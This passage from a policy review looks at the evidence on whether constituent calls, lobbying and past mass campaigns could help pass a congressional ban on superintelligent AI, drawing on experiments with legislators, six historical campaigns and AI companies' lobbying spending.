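New Mexico's legislature has only 112 members, so even if all of them took part, each group had no more than 56. Legislators also talk to each other. If those who received the survey results passed them on, some of the control group would have learned them too, and the comparison would understate the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes to allow for this and concluded that the total effect was about twice as large as originally reported. Coppock (2017) withdrew that conclusion because of a coding error. In the corrected analysis, the best estimate was that receiving the results directly made a legislator 25 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, with a 95% range from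 63 points less likely to 18 points more likely. That range is too wide to refute the original result, partly because the analysis estimates two effects from very few legislators.

Telling legislators accurately what their voters think can lose a bill votes if those voters don't like it. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards to a ban, so a campaign that sent every member of Congress accurate results from their district on that question would probably help a milder bill.

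### Briefings from lobbyists

Camp and colleagues tested whether lobbyists' expertise sways legislators. In their first experiment, in a southern state in 2016, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in person. The researchers randomly chose which of 81 legislators he would meet and which four of 16 veterans' bills he would discuss with each. He met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. They cosponsored, or publicly signed on to, 13.5% of the bills he was meant to discuss with them, compared with 16.3% in the control group.

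A staff member from the legislature's own veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate. By chance, though, the staffer was more often assigned two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this weakens the evidence, reducing the effect to 4 points with a 95% range that includes zero. The effect may still well be real, because the same staffer had raised cosponsorship by about 5 points in an experiment the year before.

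The other three experiments took place in a northern state. In 2016 and 2017, a college's lobbyist sent research sheets about two education programmes to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers then counted who posted support on Twitter. In 2018, the president of an association of colleges emailed legislators about student aid. None of these efforts had a detectable effect, and in the 2018 experiment no legislator in either group posted anything.

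| Treatment and place | Legislators | Outcome | Estimated effect, in points | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents' emails, New Hampshire | 120 | Votes | +20 | 2 to 38 |
| Constituents' calls, Michigan | 148 | Final vote | +12 | 0 to 25 |
| District survey results, New Mexico | At most 112 | Vote for the bill (corrected reanalysis) | −25 | −63 to 18 |
| Veteran's briefings, southern state | 81 in the whole experiment | Cosponsorship | −1.2 | −5 to 3 |
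| Staffer's briefings, same state | 81 in the whole experiment | Cosponsorship | +4.0 | −2 to 10 |
| College lobbyist, northern state, 2016 | 210 | Tweets | −1.4 | −4 to 1 |
| College lobbyist, northern state, 2017 | 206 | Tweets | −0.9 | −4 to 2 |
| Association president, northern state, 2018 | 196 | Tweets | 0 | Nobody tweeted |

The null results don't contradict the findings from Michigan and New Hampshire, because Camp and colleagues did not test messages from constituents or measure votes. A lobbyist mostly tells a legislator about the bill, while a constituent's message shows that someone in the district cares about it. The college lobbyist's experiments were narrower still, because he asked every legislator to tweet, including those in the control group, and so tested only whether the research sheets added anything to the request.

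The veteran's failure is the most uncomfortable result for the ban campaigns. He did much the same work as ControlAI's staff, who brief legislators one at a time. He knew the legislature well, met nearly everyone he was supposed to meet, and asked them to support a sympathetic group, apparently with no effect. ControlAI has one advantage in that many legislators have never heard the argument about superintelligence, whereas most have probably heard from veterans.

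### What 12 points would mean in the House

The US House of Representatives has 435 members, so a rise of 12 percentage points would be about 52 votes (435 × 0.12). A bill needs 218 votes to pass if every member votes.

| Votes before the calls | Votes after a 12-point rise | Rise needed to reach 218 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 92 | 41 points |
| 100 | 152 | 27 points |
| 180 | 232 | 9 points |
| 210 | 262 | 2 points |

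A bill that starts with 180 votes would pass, but one that starts with 40 would still fall far short. Even the New Hampshire estimate of 20 points is only half the increase that a bill starting with 40 votes needs. The House has not voted on the Sanders and Casar bill, but its support is probably much closer to 40 votes than to 180.

A ban would also have to pass the Senate, where a 12-point rise would add 12 votes and most bills need 60 to end debate. President Trump would presumably veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. To reach 290 with a 12-point rise, the bill would have to start with 238 votes, which is already a majority.

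The effect is unlikely to be 12 points for every bill. Calls can win over only members who would otherwise vote no, and most of those are not close to changing their minds. Suppose calls persuade 30% of wavering members. If a bill has 180 supporters and 100 of the other 255 members are wavering, it gains 30 votes and ends 8 short of a majority. A bill with 40 supporters has many more opponents, but party leaders have often rejected it and few members will risk breaking ranks. If only 20 are wavering, it gains 6 votes. A bill with 400 supporters can't gain 12 points, or 52 votes, because only 35 members remain.

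Camp and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt large effects, which statisticians call the piranha problem. Party leaders, lobbyists, journalists and constituents all press legislators at once, and these pressures can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same votes. Legislators must ignore most of them most of the time. A researcher who finds that one of them changed 20% of the votes on a particular bill has probably studied an unusual bill or got that result by chance.

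Bergan and Cole measured the effect of one campaign's calls in favour of a bill when nobody organised a comparable number against it. If AI companies asked their employees and customers to phone Congress to argue against a ban, those calls would presumably cancel out some of the effect.

### How many calls would that take?

A Michigan House member represents about 90,000 people, and a member of Congress about 760,000. To match the smallest dose in Michigan, 22 calls, on a per-resident basis, a campaign would need about 186 calls to each member of the US House, or 81,000 altogether, which a national movement could achieve. But calls per resident may be the wrong measure. *Writing Your Representatives* cites 1,000–1,500 contacts a week for a congressional office in 2013 and suggests the number may have reached 3,000 since. At that rate, 186 calls over two weeks would be about 3% of the contacts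 an office received.

The review also includes a rough model of how many messages it takes to change the result of one vote. The model combines conservative versions of the experimental effects with the share of past congressional votes that a small shift would have reversed. It then scales up for population and doubles the answer because Congress gets more attention than a state legislature. The median estimate is 17,000 messages for Michigan and 2.2 million for Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. A campaign of 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing a result in Congress. The doubling is a guess. The model is also almost certainly too optimistic for a ban, because it starts from bills that reached a vote, many of which were decided by narrow margins.

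A British experiment shows how many supporters such a campaign might need. In the summer of 2019, People's Vote, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit, selected 119,362 supporters whose members of Parliament had not backed one. It emailed a random four-fifths of them, asking them to write to their MP. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues found that 3.4% of those emailed did so through the campaign's website, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The emails produced an extra 3,344 messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each. At that response rate, a campaign would need to email about 22 million people to send Congress 2.2 million messages, even if everyone who responded wrote to a representative and both senators.

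The researchers did not measure whether the messages changed any MP's vote. Parliament had rejected a second referendum by 12 votes that April. According to the campaign, support from seven more MPs would have been enough to win, but no second referendum was held.

Better appeals can raise the response rate. Magee describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with the 3,750 members of a health-care group. A standard email persuaded 3.7% of recipients to sign a pledge, while one that quoted the member's own earlier words persuaded 11%. Frightening appeals may work less well for ban campaigns. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Warnings that it threatened readers' health or food made them more concerned, but the health warning reduced the number who signed a petition by 13% and the food warning by 15%. Levine and Kline think the warnings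 made people feel short of resources and so less willing to give their time. Nobody knows whether warnings of extinction have the same effect, but a campaign with a large mailing list could easily test it.

### From a state bill to a ban in Congress

None of the experiments on votes took place in Congress. New Hampshire legislators read their own email, while members of Congress usually see a weekly total that an intern helped compile. Members of Congress also vote with their parties more reliably than many state legislators, and lobbyists have often worked for years on the subjects they vote on.

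The closest evidence from Congress is discouraging, though not experimental. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked members' positions on the North American Free Trade Agreement before the House vote in November 1993. They found no evidence that members changed their positions when opinion in their constituencies changed, and suggest that interest groups may have mattered more. Like an AI ban, the agreement was a prominent proposal that large companies and unions fought over.

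Legislators may agree with their voters because voters elect people who share their ideology, or because legislators fear losing the next election. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular state laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. The results mostly fit the first explanation and give little support to the second. If the first is right, a campaign might change more votes by electing different legislators than by calling current ones.

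Bergan expects calls to have a smaller effect on publicised and polarising issues. Hardly anyone in Michigan was following the bullying bill, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it, so 22 calls could tell a legislator something new. On abortion or gun control, legislators already know what their voters think and have usually made up their minds. A ban on superintelligence falls between these cases. Few voters treat AI as a priority, so calls could still inform legislators, but the parties have begun to divide over it.

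Legislators who have taken a side also discount people who disagree with them. In an experiment Bergan describes, Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local officials to judge a hypothetical letter from a constituent. Officials rated the writer as less knowledgeable when the letter opposed their own view. In a similar experiment on the minimum wage, Bergan and two colleagues found that officials rated a writer's understanding higher if the letter cited a study, and that claiming to have read a lot about the subject helped less. Template letters about AI should therefore probably keep their references to research.

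An obscure AI bill may be easier for both callers and donors to influence. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) analyses 666 votes in the US House from 2005 to 2018. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents the more money they received from groups on the other side, and the effect was larger when natural disasters and similar events distracted the press. There may also be a limit to how many messages are useful on an obscure bill. In a survey of state legislators, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* found that a higher volume of messages made no difference on prominent issues and counted against the senders on obscure ones. The suggested reason is that emails are now so easy to send that their volume no longer shows how much people care. The survey did not measure votes,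 but it gives another reason to doubt that 65 calls are three times as effective as 22.

This suggests that calls would have a much smaller effect on a ban than on the Michigan bill. An effect of 2 points, or about 9 votes in the House, would be less surprising than one of 12 points. Calls are probably more likely to change votes on the milder AI Kill Switch Act than on the ban the campaigns want, because the Act has not yet become a test of party loyalty and so is closer to the kind of bill on which calls have worked.

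### Before there is a vote

In recent Congresses, only a few percent of bills became law, and most never reached a vote in either chamber. Until a vote is scheduled, calls can affect only other decisions, such as who sponsors a bill, who gets a meeting or what a committee takes up.

Cosponsorship is the easiest of these to change because it commits a member to less than a deciding vote does. The caucus staffer's earlier experiment raised the cosponsorship rate by about 5 percentage points, from a base of nearly 10%. The same rise in the US House would bring a bill about 22 new cosponsors. Cosponsors show colleagues that supporting a bill is safe and make it harder for a committee to dismiss, though they can't pass it by themselves. However, the staffer worked inside the legislature, and none of these experiments tested whether constituents' calls win cosponsors.

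Personal contact may help win other public commitments from legislators. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others (2022) that tested lobbying legislative staff. It raised their legislators' public support for an education programme by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner. Volunteers can't easily do that, though a constituent who visits the office may come closer to it than one who phones.

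Constituents have some advantage in getting meetings. Magee reports an experiment in which 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff filled in a mock diary. They favoured requests from constituents, while a connection to a political action committee, which gives money to candidates, made no significant difference. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports a different result from real meeting requests. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and randomly described the people who would attend as local constituents or as local donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors.

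Setting the agenda may matter most, but researchers know the least about it. Camp and colleagues note that the lobbyists in their study arrived after the bills were written, and that lobbying may achieve more while legislators are still deciding what to propose. Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies connect lobbying to a bill's final outcome. That outcome often depends on a committee chair or party leader, who may have little reason to listen to callers from outside their constituency. For example, only Texans are Ted Cruz's constituents, no matter how many people in other states want his committee to hold a hearing on superintelligence.

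House members can force a vote without their leaders' consent if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. Signatures are public, so callers can ask a member to sign a specific petition and check whether the member did, but a bill that can attract 218 signatures already has a majority. The Sanders and Casar bill has very little time left, because bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors will have to introduce it again, but a call in December 2026 can still be useful if it persuades a member to cosponsor the next version.

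## When have mass campaigns changed what a legislature did?

In the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments, each legislator received a handful of emails or a few dozen calls about a little-known bill. Some national campaigns have sent Congress millions of messages about widely followed bills, but these campaigns had no control group, so nobody knows how the same members would have voted without the messages.

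Six campaigns suggest when mass pressure works. Three tried to stop a measure and three tried to get one adopted. They can illustrate a pattern but not prove one, because they are famous cases rather than a random sample and include no failed attempt to stop a measure.

### The internet blackout, 2012

Two bills, the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have made it easier to stop American websites and search engines from sending visitors to foreign sites that pirated films and music. Opponents feared censorship and wanted Congress to drop both bills. *Online companies win piracy fight* (Fram, 2012) reports that a few weeks earlier the bills had seemed headed for quiet, bipartisan approval.

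On 18 January 2012, at least 75,000 websites, including Wikipedia, went dark for the day. Organisers counted 3 million emails to Congress and 7 million signatures on Google's petition. The digital-rights group EFF reported that 8 million people used Wikipedia to look up their representatives' phone numbers, but far fewer seem to have called. Craigslist counted 30,000 calls. These are the campaigners' own figures, but even half that many emails would average about 2,800 per member of Congress.

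Neither bill came to a vote. The best record of the change is a tally of members' public positions kept by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom.

| Position on the bills | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | No such category yet | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Most of the new opponents had not previously taken a position, and the number of supporters fell by only 15. Some of the members leaning no would have accepted an amended bill. ProPublica's tally is approximate because it relied on readers to report changes, but it found nobody who came out in favour that day. On 20 January the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed a vote planned for the 24th, and the House committee postponed its work too.

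Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012) instead attributes much of the bills' defeat to lobbying by technology companies. Campaign donations don't support this very well. Fram reports that over six years, sitting senators had received $14.4 million from entertainment groups that backed the bills and $2 million from internet groups that opposed them. The companies' greater advantage was probably their audience, since few campaigns can put a message on Google's home page.

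Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, traced the debate through 9,757 online stories. They found that technology journalists, bloggers and non-profits had spent more than a year turning an argument about piracy into one about censorship. The White House had also announced that it did not support the bills four days before the blackout. Benkler and colleagues still conclude that the protest "closed the deal", and the timing makes this hard to dispute, because lobbyists don't usually win over 70 members in a day.

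### The attempt to repeal Obamacare, 2017

In 2017 Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, and they had promised for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare. Callers wanted them to keep the law.

Congress had never received so many calls. In February 2017, the office of the Senate's Democratic leader estimated that the Senate alone was getting 1.5 million a day, according to Political Wire (2017). Those calls concerned almost everything President Trump had done since taking office. Resistbot's users sent 1.6 million messages to officials by the end of July, and 42% of those it analysed were about health care (Resistbot, 2017). If that share held for all the messages, roughly 670,000 were about health care. In one Republican senator's office, 90% of the people who called about health care wanted to keep the Affordable Care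 Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP congressional offices flooded with Obamacare calls, emails*.

The House passed a repeal bill anyway, by 217 to 213, on 4 May. The last version failed in the Senate by 51 to 49 on 28 July, when Susan Collins, John McCain and Lisa Murkowski voted against it with all the Democrats. One more Republican vote would have produced a tie, which the vice-president would have broken in favour of repeal.

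A better comparison is with December 2015, when the Senate passed a repeal bill by 52 to 47. In July 2017 it rejected a very similar bill by 55 to 45, with six Republicans who had supported repeal in 2015 voting no. The callers may have changed those senators' minds, but the stakes had also changed, because everyone knew in 2015 that President Obama would veto the bill, and by 2017 Trump was waiting to sign one.

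The best rival explanation is that the expected consequences of repeal turned senators against it. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a repeal bill would leave 32 million more people uninsured, a figure the machinists' union (IAM) cited in *Keep up the Pressure*. Doctors' and hospitals' associations opposed the Senate bills, and some asked their members to phone, as the American Thoracic Society did in *The ATS urges members to call their senators NOW* (2017). McCain also objected to the rushed procedure. The vote was so close that several of these influences could each have been decisive, possibly including the calls.

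### The moratorium on state AI laws, 2025

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main budget bill by a single vote, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. This was an extreme form of preemption (a federal law overriding state laws) because it offered no federal rules in their place. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents wanted the Senate to delete it.

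The volume of contact was modest by the standards of 2012. Axios (2025) reported that a petition had more than 25,000 signatures by 4 June. The campaign group Demand Progress (2025) says it prompted more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", though that figure may include messages on other subjects. On 30 June, the day before the vote, Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis spent hours attacking the provision on Bannon's show. According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis said afterwards that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. If all of those contacts went to Republicans, the 53 Republican senators received about 170 each on average.

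That morning the provision still seemed to have enough votes. Ted Cruz had agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the provision's most prominent Republican critic. The compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted some child-safety laws, but Blackburn abandoned it that evening. Her vote and those of two other Republicans brought the opponents to 50, and Collins made it 51. At about four the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the provision, with Cruz in the majority. The contest was closer than that margin suggests, because once the provision was certain to lose, no Republican gained anything by defending it.

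Other factors could also explain the defeat. Inside Privacy reported that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the provision, and The Markup (2025) reported that the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals did too. Cruz had tied the moratorium to federal grants, and opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of $42 billion for broadband, Axios (2025) reported. Davis also urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet, and Trump never made the statement that might have kept Republicans united.

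The compromise's wording may have mattered most. Lawyers at the research group LawAI found that it might not protect the child-safety and artists' laws Blackburn cared about, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Advocacy groups got the analysis to Senate leaders on the day she changed her mind. Her office denies that Bannon persuaded her. The calls probably made it easier for other Republicans to follow her, but the legal analysis seems to have had at least as much influence.

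Transformer's editor doubted that this was much of a victory for people worried about catastrophic risks. He thought the Senate would probably have passed a moratorium that blocked only state rules on extreme risks, because many of the provision's opponents cared about children, artists and consumers.

### The nuclear freeze, 1982 and 1983

The freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. This demand is closer to an AI ban than those of the other five campaigns, because it also required two rivals to halt a race.

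Rally attendance and referendum votes are a better measure of the nuclear freeze campaign's size than letters. About a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and that autumn some 18 million Americans voted on the freeze in local and state referendums, with 60% in favour, according to the anti-nuclear group Nukewatch.

Congress was harder to win over. In the week of the rally, a Senate committee rejected a freeze and endorsed President Reagan's plan for negotiated reductions instead (The Christian Science Monitor, *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal*, 1982). On 5 August the House did the same by 204 votes to 202 (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* reports that the White House had written to or telephoned virtually every wavering member.

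On 4 May 1983 the US House passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The freeze side had gained 76 votes in nine months. The Democrats had won 26 more seats in the November 1982 election, which could explain about a third of the gain.

Much of the rest may have come from changes to the text. Shortly before the final vote, Reagan's supporters amended the resolution so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate never adopted it. Three weeks later the same House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, so dozens of members must have voted for both the freeze and the missile.

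Historians and activists still disagree about whether the movement influenced later arms control. Waging Nonviolence (2012), a publication sympathetic to protest movements, credits it with creating the conditions for Reagan to drop his refusal to negotiate. This overstates the change, because his administration had opened talks on missiles in Europe in 1981 and on long-range weapons in June 1982. Supporters can reply that those talks were a response to protest, first in Europe and then in the United States. The White House took the movement seriously enough to set up a special group in 1982 to counter it.

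But the first big agreement came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader, and Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up for it. Public pressure plausibly made Reagan more eager to negotiate, but it explains much less about why the Soviet Union then accepted terms it had earlier refused.

### Background checks for gun buyers, 2013

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, then proposed extending background checks to most commercial gun sales, including those at gun shows and online. The White House, activists and some of the victims' families campaigned for stricter gun laws for four months, according to Q13 Fox's *Senate defeats expanded background checks for gun sales*. There seems to be no reliable count of calls and letters on either side.

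Nearly every poll found that 85–91% of Americans supported expanded background checks for gun purchases, according to Brookings (2013). On 11 April 2013, 68 senators voted to begin debating gun legislation. Six days later, Manchin and Toomey's proposal to expand the checks received 54 of the 60 votes it needed. MPR News' *Gun control loses* (2013) explains that Reid, the 55th supporter, switched his vote to no so that he could call another vote later.

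Backer (2013), in *Fears, Filibusters, and Financing*, blames the Senate's rules and the campaign finance laws for the proposal's failure. He is clearly right about the rules, since the proposal would have passed the Senate if it had needed only a simple majority, though the Republican House might well have ignored it.

The polls may also have exaggerated support for the actual proposal. A week after the vote, 65% of Americans thought the Senate should have passed it and 29% agreed with the Senate's rejection of it, according to Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013). That is still a large majority, but it is at least 20 percentage points smaller than the majority that supported the general idea.

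Opponents of the proposal also seem to have cared more. Four Democrats from rural states voted no, three of whom were up for re-election the next year. A liberal group promised to run ads against those three, but they evidently feared gun owners more. The fourth, Heidi Heitkamp, explained that she had heard overwhelmingly from people in North Dakota. Constituents' calls may therefore have helped defeat a popular measure. In 2022, after another school massacre, Congress tightened checks on buyers under 21.

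### The landmine treaty, 1997

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, formally launched in October 1992, wanted governments to give up antipersonnel mines completely. It mostly lobbied ministers and diplomats, so it tells us more about governments than legislatures, although Congress had already suspended American exports of the mines in 1992. By mid-1997 the campaign included more than 1,000 organisations from 54 countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. This figure doesn't measure how many people wrote to officials.

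The International Campaign to Ban Landmines failed in its first attempt to win a ban. Talks in 1996 required consensus, which let opponents such as India and China weaken the text until it had almost no effect, according to the Institute for Policy Studies. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a ban to write one without the others. In September 1997, 89 states adopted the resulting treaty. The campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in October, and 122 states signed the treaty in December, a rise that Human Rights Watch (2011) attributes partly to the prize.

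The circumstances may matter more than the prize. Faure-Brac, in *The Ottawa Process*, lists the end of the Cold War and the leadership of small states among the reasons for success. Many of the states that signed also had little need for mines. The United States thought it did need them, particularly to defend South Korea. Groves and Bromund were still making that argument in 2010, in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*.

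The mine ban treaty did a lot of good without the great powers. Its members and others have destroyed more than 40 million mines since 1997, according to Harvard International Review's *All Mine*. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian invasion, so even a successful ban can lose members that feel threatened.

### Why stopping a law is easier than passing one

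A bill must get through many stages, and its opponents need to win at only one. If a bill has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then get the president's signature, with an independent 70% chance at each of the five stages, its overall chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A campaign that guarantees the bill's success at one stage raises this to 0.7⁴, or about 24%, while a campaign that guarantees its defeat at one stage lowers it to zero.

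Vote thresholds add to the advantage. In 2013, 45 senators were enough to stop background checks. Opponents of Affordable Care Act repeal in 2017 and of the AI moratorium in 2025 needed 51, because special rules for budget bills would have let the majority party pass either measure with 50 votes and the vice-president. But Democrats already on their side supplied nearly all of those 51 votes.

People can also oppose the same bill for different reasons. Unions, evangelicals and Bannon's audience could all reject the moratorium without agreeing on what AI laws should contain. After the vote, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said it was easy to agree "on what we don't want" and harder to agree on what to do instead. Benkler and colleagues warned that the success against SOPA might not carry over to other debates, partly because the protesters only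 had to block legislation.

Campaigns to block a bill or nominee still often fail. In February 2017 the Senate received more than twice its previous record volume of calls, largely about Trump's cabinet nominees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Constituent calls to Congress in Philly NJ PA about Trump*. Betsy DeVos, the most contested nominee, became education secretary anyway when the vice-president broke a tie.

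A victory may not last, either. Later in 2017 Congress abolished the penalty for going without health insurance, an important part of Obamacare. Preemption of state AI laws came up again as a possible addition to the annual defence bill in December 2025, five months after the 99 to 1 vote. Semafor reported that it failed because Republicans were divided.

By June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House had drafted a three-year version of preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Opponents have to defeat every such proposal, since preemption takes effect if even one is enacted.

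### Where a ban on general AI fits

| Campaign | Aim | Was a decision near? | Powerful allies | Demand | Were the parties divided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPA and PIPA | Stop | Yes, within a week | Google, Wikipedia | Drop two bills | No |
| Obamacare repeal | Stop | Yes | Doctors and hospitals | Keep an existing law | Yes, sharply |
| AI moratorium | Stop | Yes, within hours | Governors, unions, churches | Delete one provision | Republicans split |
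| Nuclear freeze | Pass | Yes, in the House | Democratic leaders, churches | Halt an arms race, details to follow | Mostly |
| Background checks | Pass | Yes | The White House | Check more gun buyers | Mostly |
| Landmine treaty | Pass | Yes, a fixed signing date | Canada and other governments | Ban one weapon | Not along party lines |
| Ban on general AI | Pass | No | Some unions and religious leaders | Ban systems that are hard to define | Increasingly, with splits inside both |

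The ban has most in common with the freeze and background checks. Its supporters need to pass a law, the president opposes the ban, and rich companies would lose a great deal. No vote is near, so a blackout like Wikipedia's could not be timed to one. In mid-September 2026, some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards of any kind, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

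Polls are weaker evidence that a ban would pass than campaigners might hope. Support for background checks was well above the 68% that Data for Progress found for the Sanders and Casar proposal, and the alternative was to leave the law unchanged. A ban on AI also has to compete with milder bills that most voters seem to prefer.

The campaign for a ban resembles the successful campaigns mainly in drawing supporters from both left and right. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, urged him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They were asking for licensing, though, and the coalition might shrink if the demand became a ban. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that likely Democratic presidential candidates were also avoiding Sanders's proposal, while midterm candidates from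 both parties were quicker to support a pause on data centres. Data centres have specific sites and planning applications, which give their opponents a concrete, local demand that the campaign for a ban on superintelligence lacks.

The landmine campaign also had a simple demand, but it could show people the injuries that mines had already caused. Campaigners for an AI ban can point to the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody. The landmine campaign also went ahead without the great powers. Doing the same would not help the AI campaigners much.

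If a future House takes up a ban, the freeze suggests that members could escape the pressure by turning it into a non-binding resolution that urges the president to negotiate, adding an amendment that his supporters can accept, and passing it by a wide margin. Callers who want more would also have to ask about binding votes, such as those on spending or limits to training.

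## How do lobbying and campaign money affect the chance of regulation?

AI companies try to influence the same members of Congress that the campaigns' supporters phone, and they can pay people to do it full time. They employ registered lobbyists and draft bills, and their executives and investors pay for election advertising. They can also influence a legislator without spending anything if she expects them to attack her at the next election. The best-supported effect of money is that it gets donors meetings. It probably also helps keep bills from reaching a vote, though that is harder to show. It seems to change few votes directly.

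### Lobbyists

American companies must report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

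The AI laboratories still spend less on lobbying than the older companies, but the gap is narrowing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* from the Norwegian news site digi.no. Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, about as much as in previous years. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter.

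These sums are tiny for companies of this size. The $7.5 million comes to about $14,000 for each member of Congress, while OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. The reports are also a poor measure of opposition to a ban. They combine AI safety with chip exports, data centres, copyright and any other issues the company lobbies on, and they don't show which side it took. Members have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, so lobbyists have many issues to work on besides a ban.

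Anthropic lobbies for some AI regulation, and safety groups have their own lobbyists and rich donors, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has supported many safety groups for years. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute most of its wealth in a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

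### Writing the alternative

A company can also draft a law it wants and look for a legislator to introduce it. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators who test AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

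The rule about courts matters most, because it reverses the burden of proof. Bengio's proposed licensing would require a developer to show that its model was safe, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that the model was dangerous, relying on the developer for much of the evidence. The government would also find it hard to show that a risk was "imminent" if, as supporters of a ban expect, the risk becomes obvious only when it is too late.

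Legislators find draft bills useful because their offices are small and few of their staff know much about AI. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly supply research, wording and tactical advice to members who already agree with them but lack the time to do the work. They rarely convert opponents.

A company could hurt a ban more by writing mandatory safety standards than by openly opposing the ban. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred such standards to a ban, but the question did not specify how strict they would be. The company can therefore offer legislators a popular alternative that requires little of the company.

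Outsiders can push back once they have seen the text. Amodei's November outline for legislation, which includes audits and speed limits, followed criticism in October and may have been partly a response to it. Campaigners also write drafts, such as MIRI's international agreement, but a legislator who prefers not to fight the industry will find Anthropic's draft much easier to introduce.

### Two networks with opposite aims

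Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, companies and rich individuals have been free to spend unlimited sums on elections, usually through super PACs, which can buy advertising for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them.

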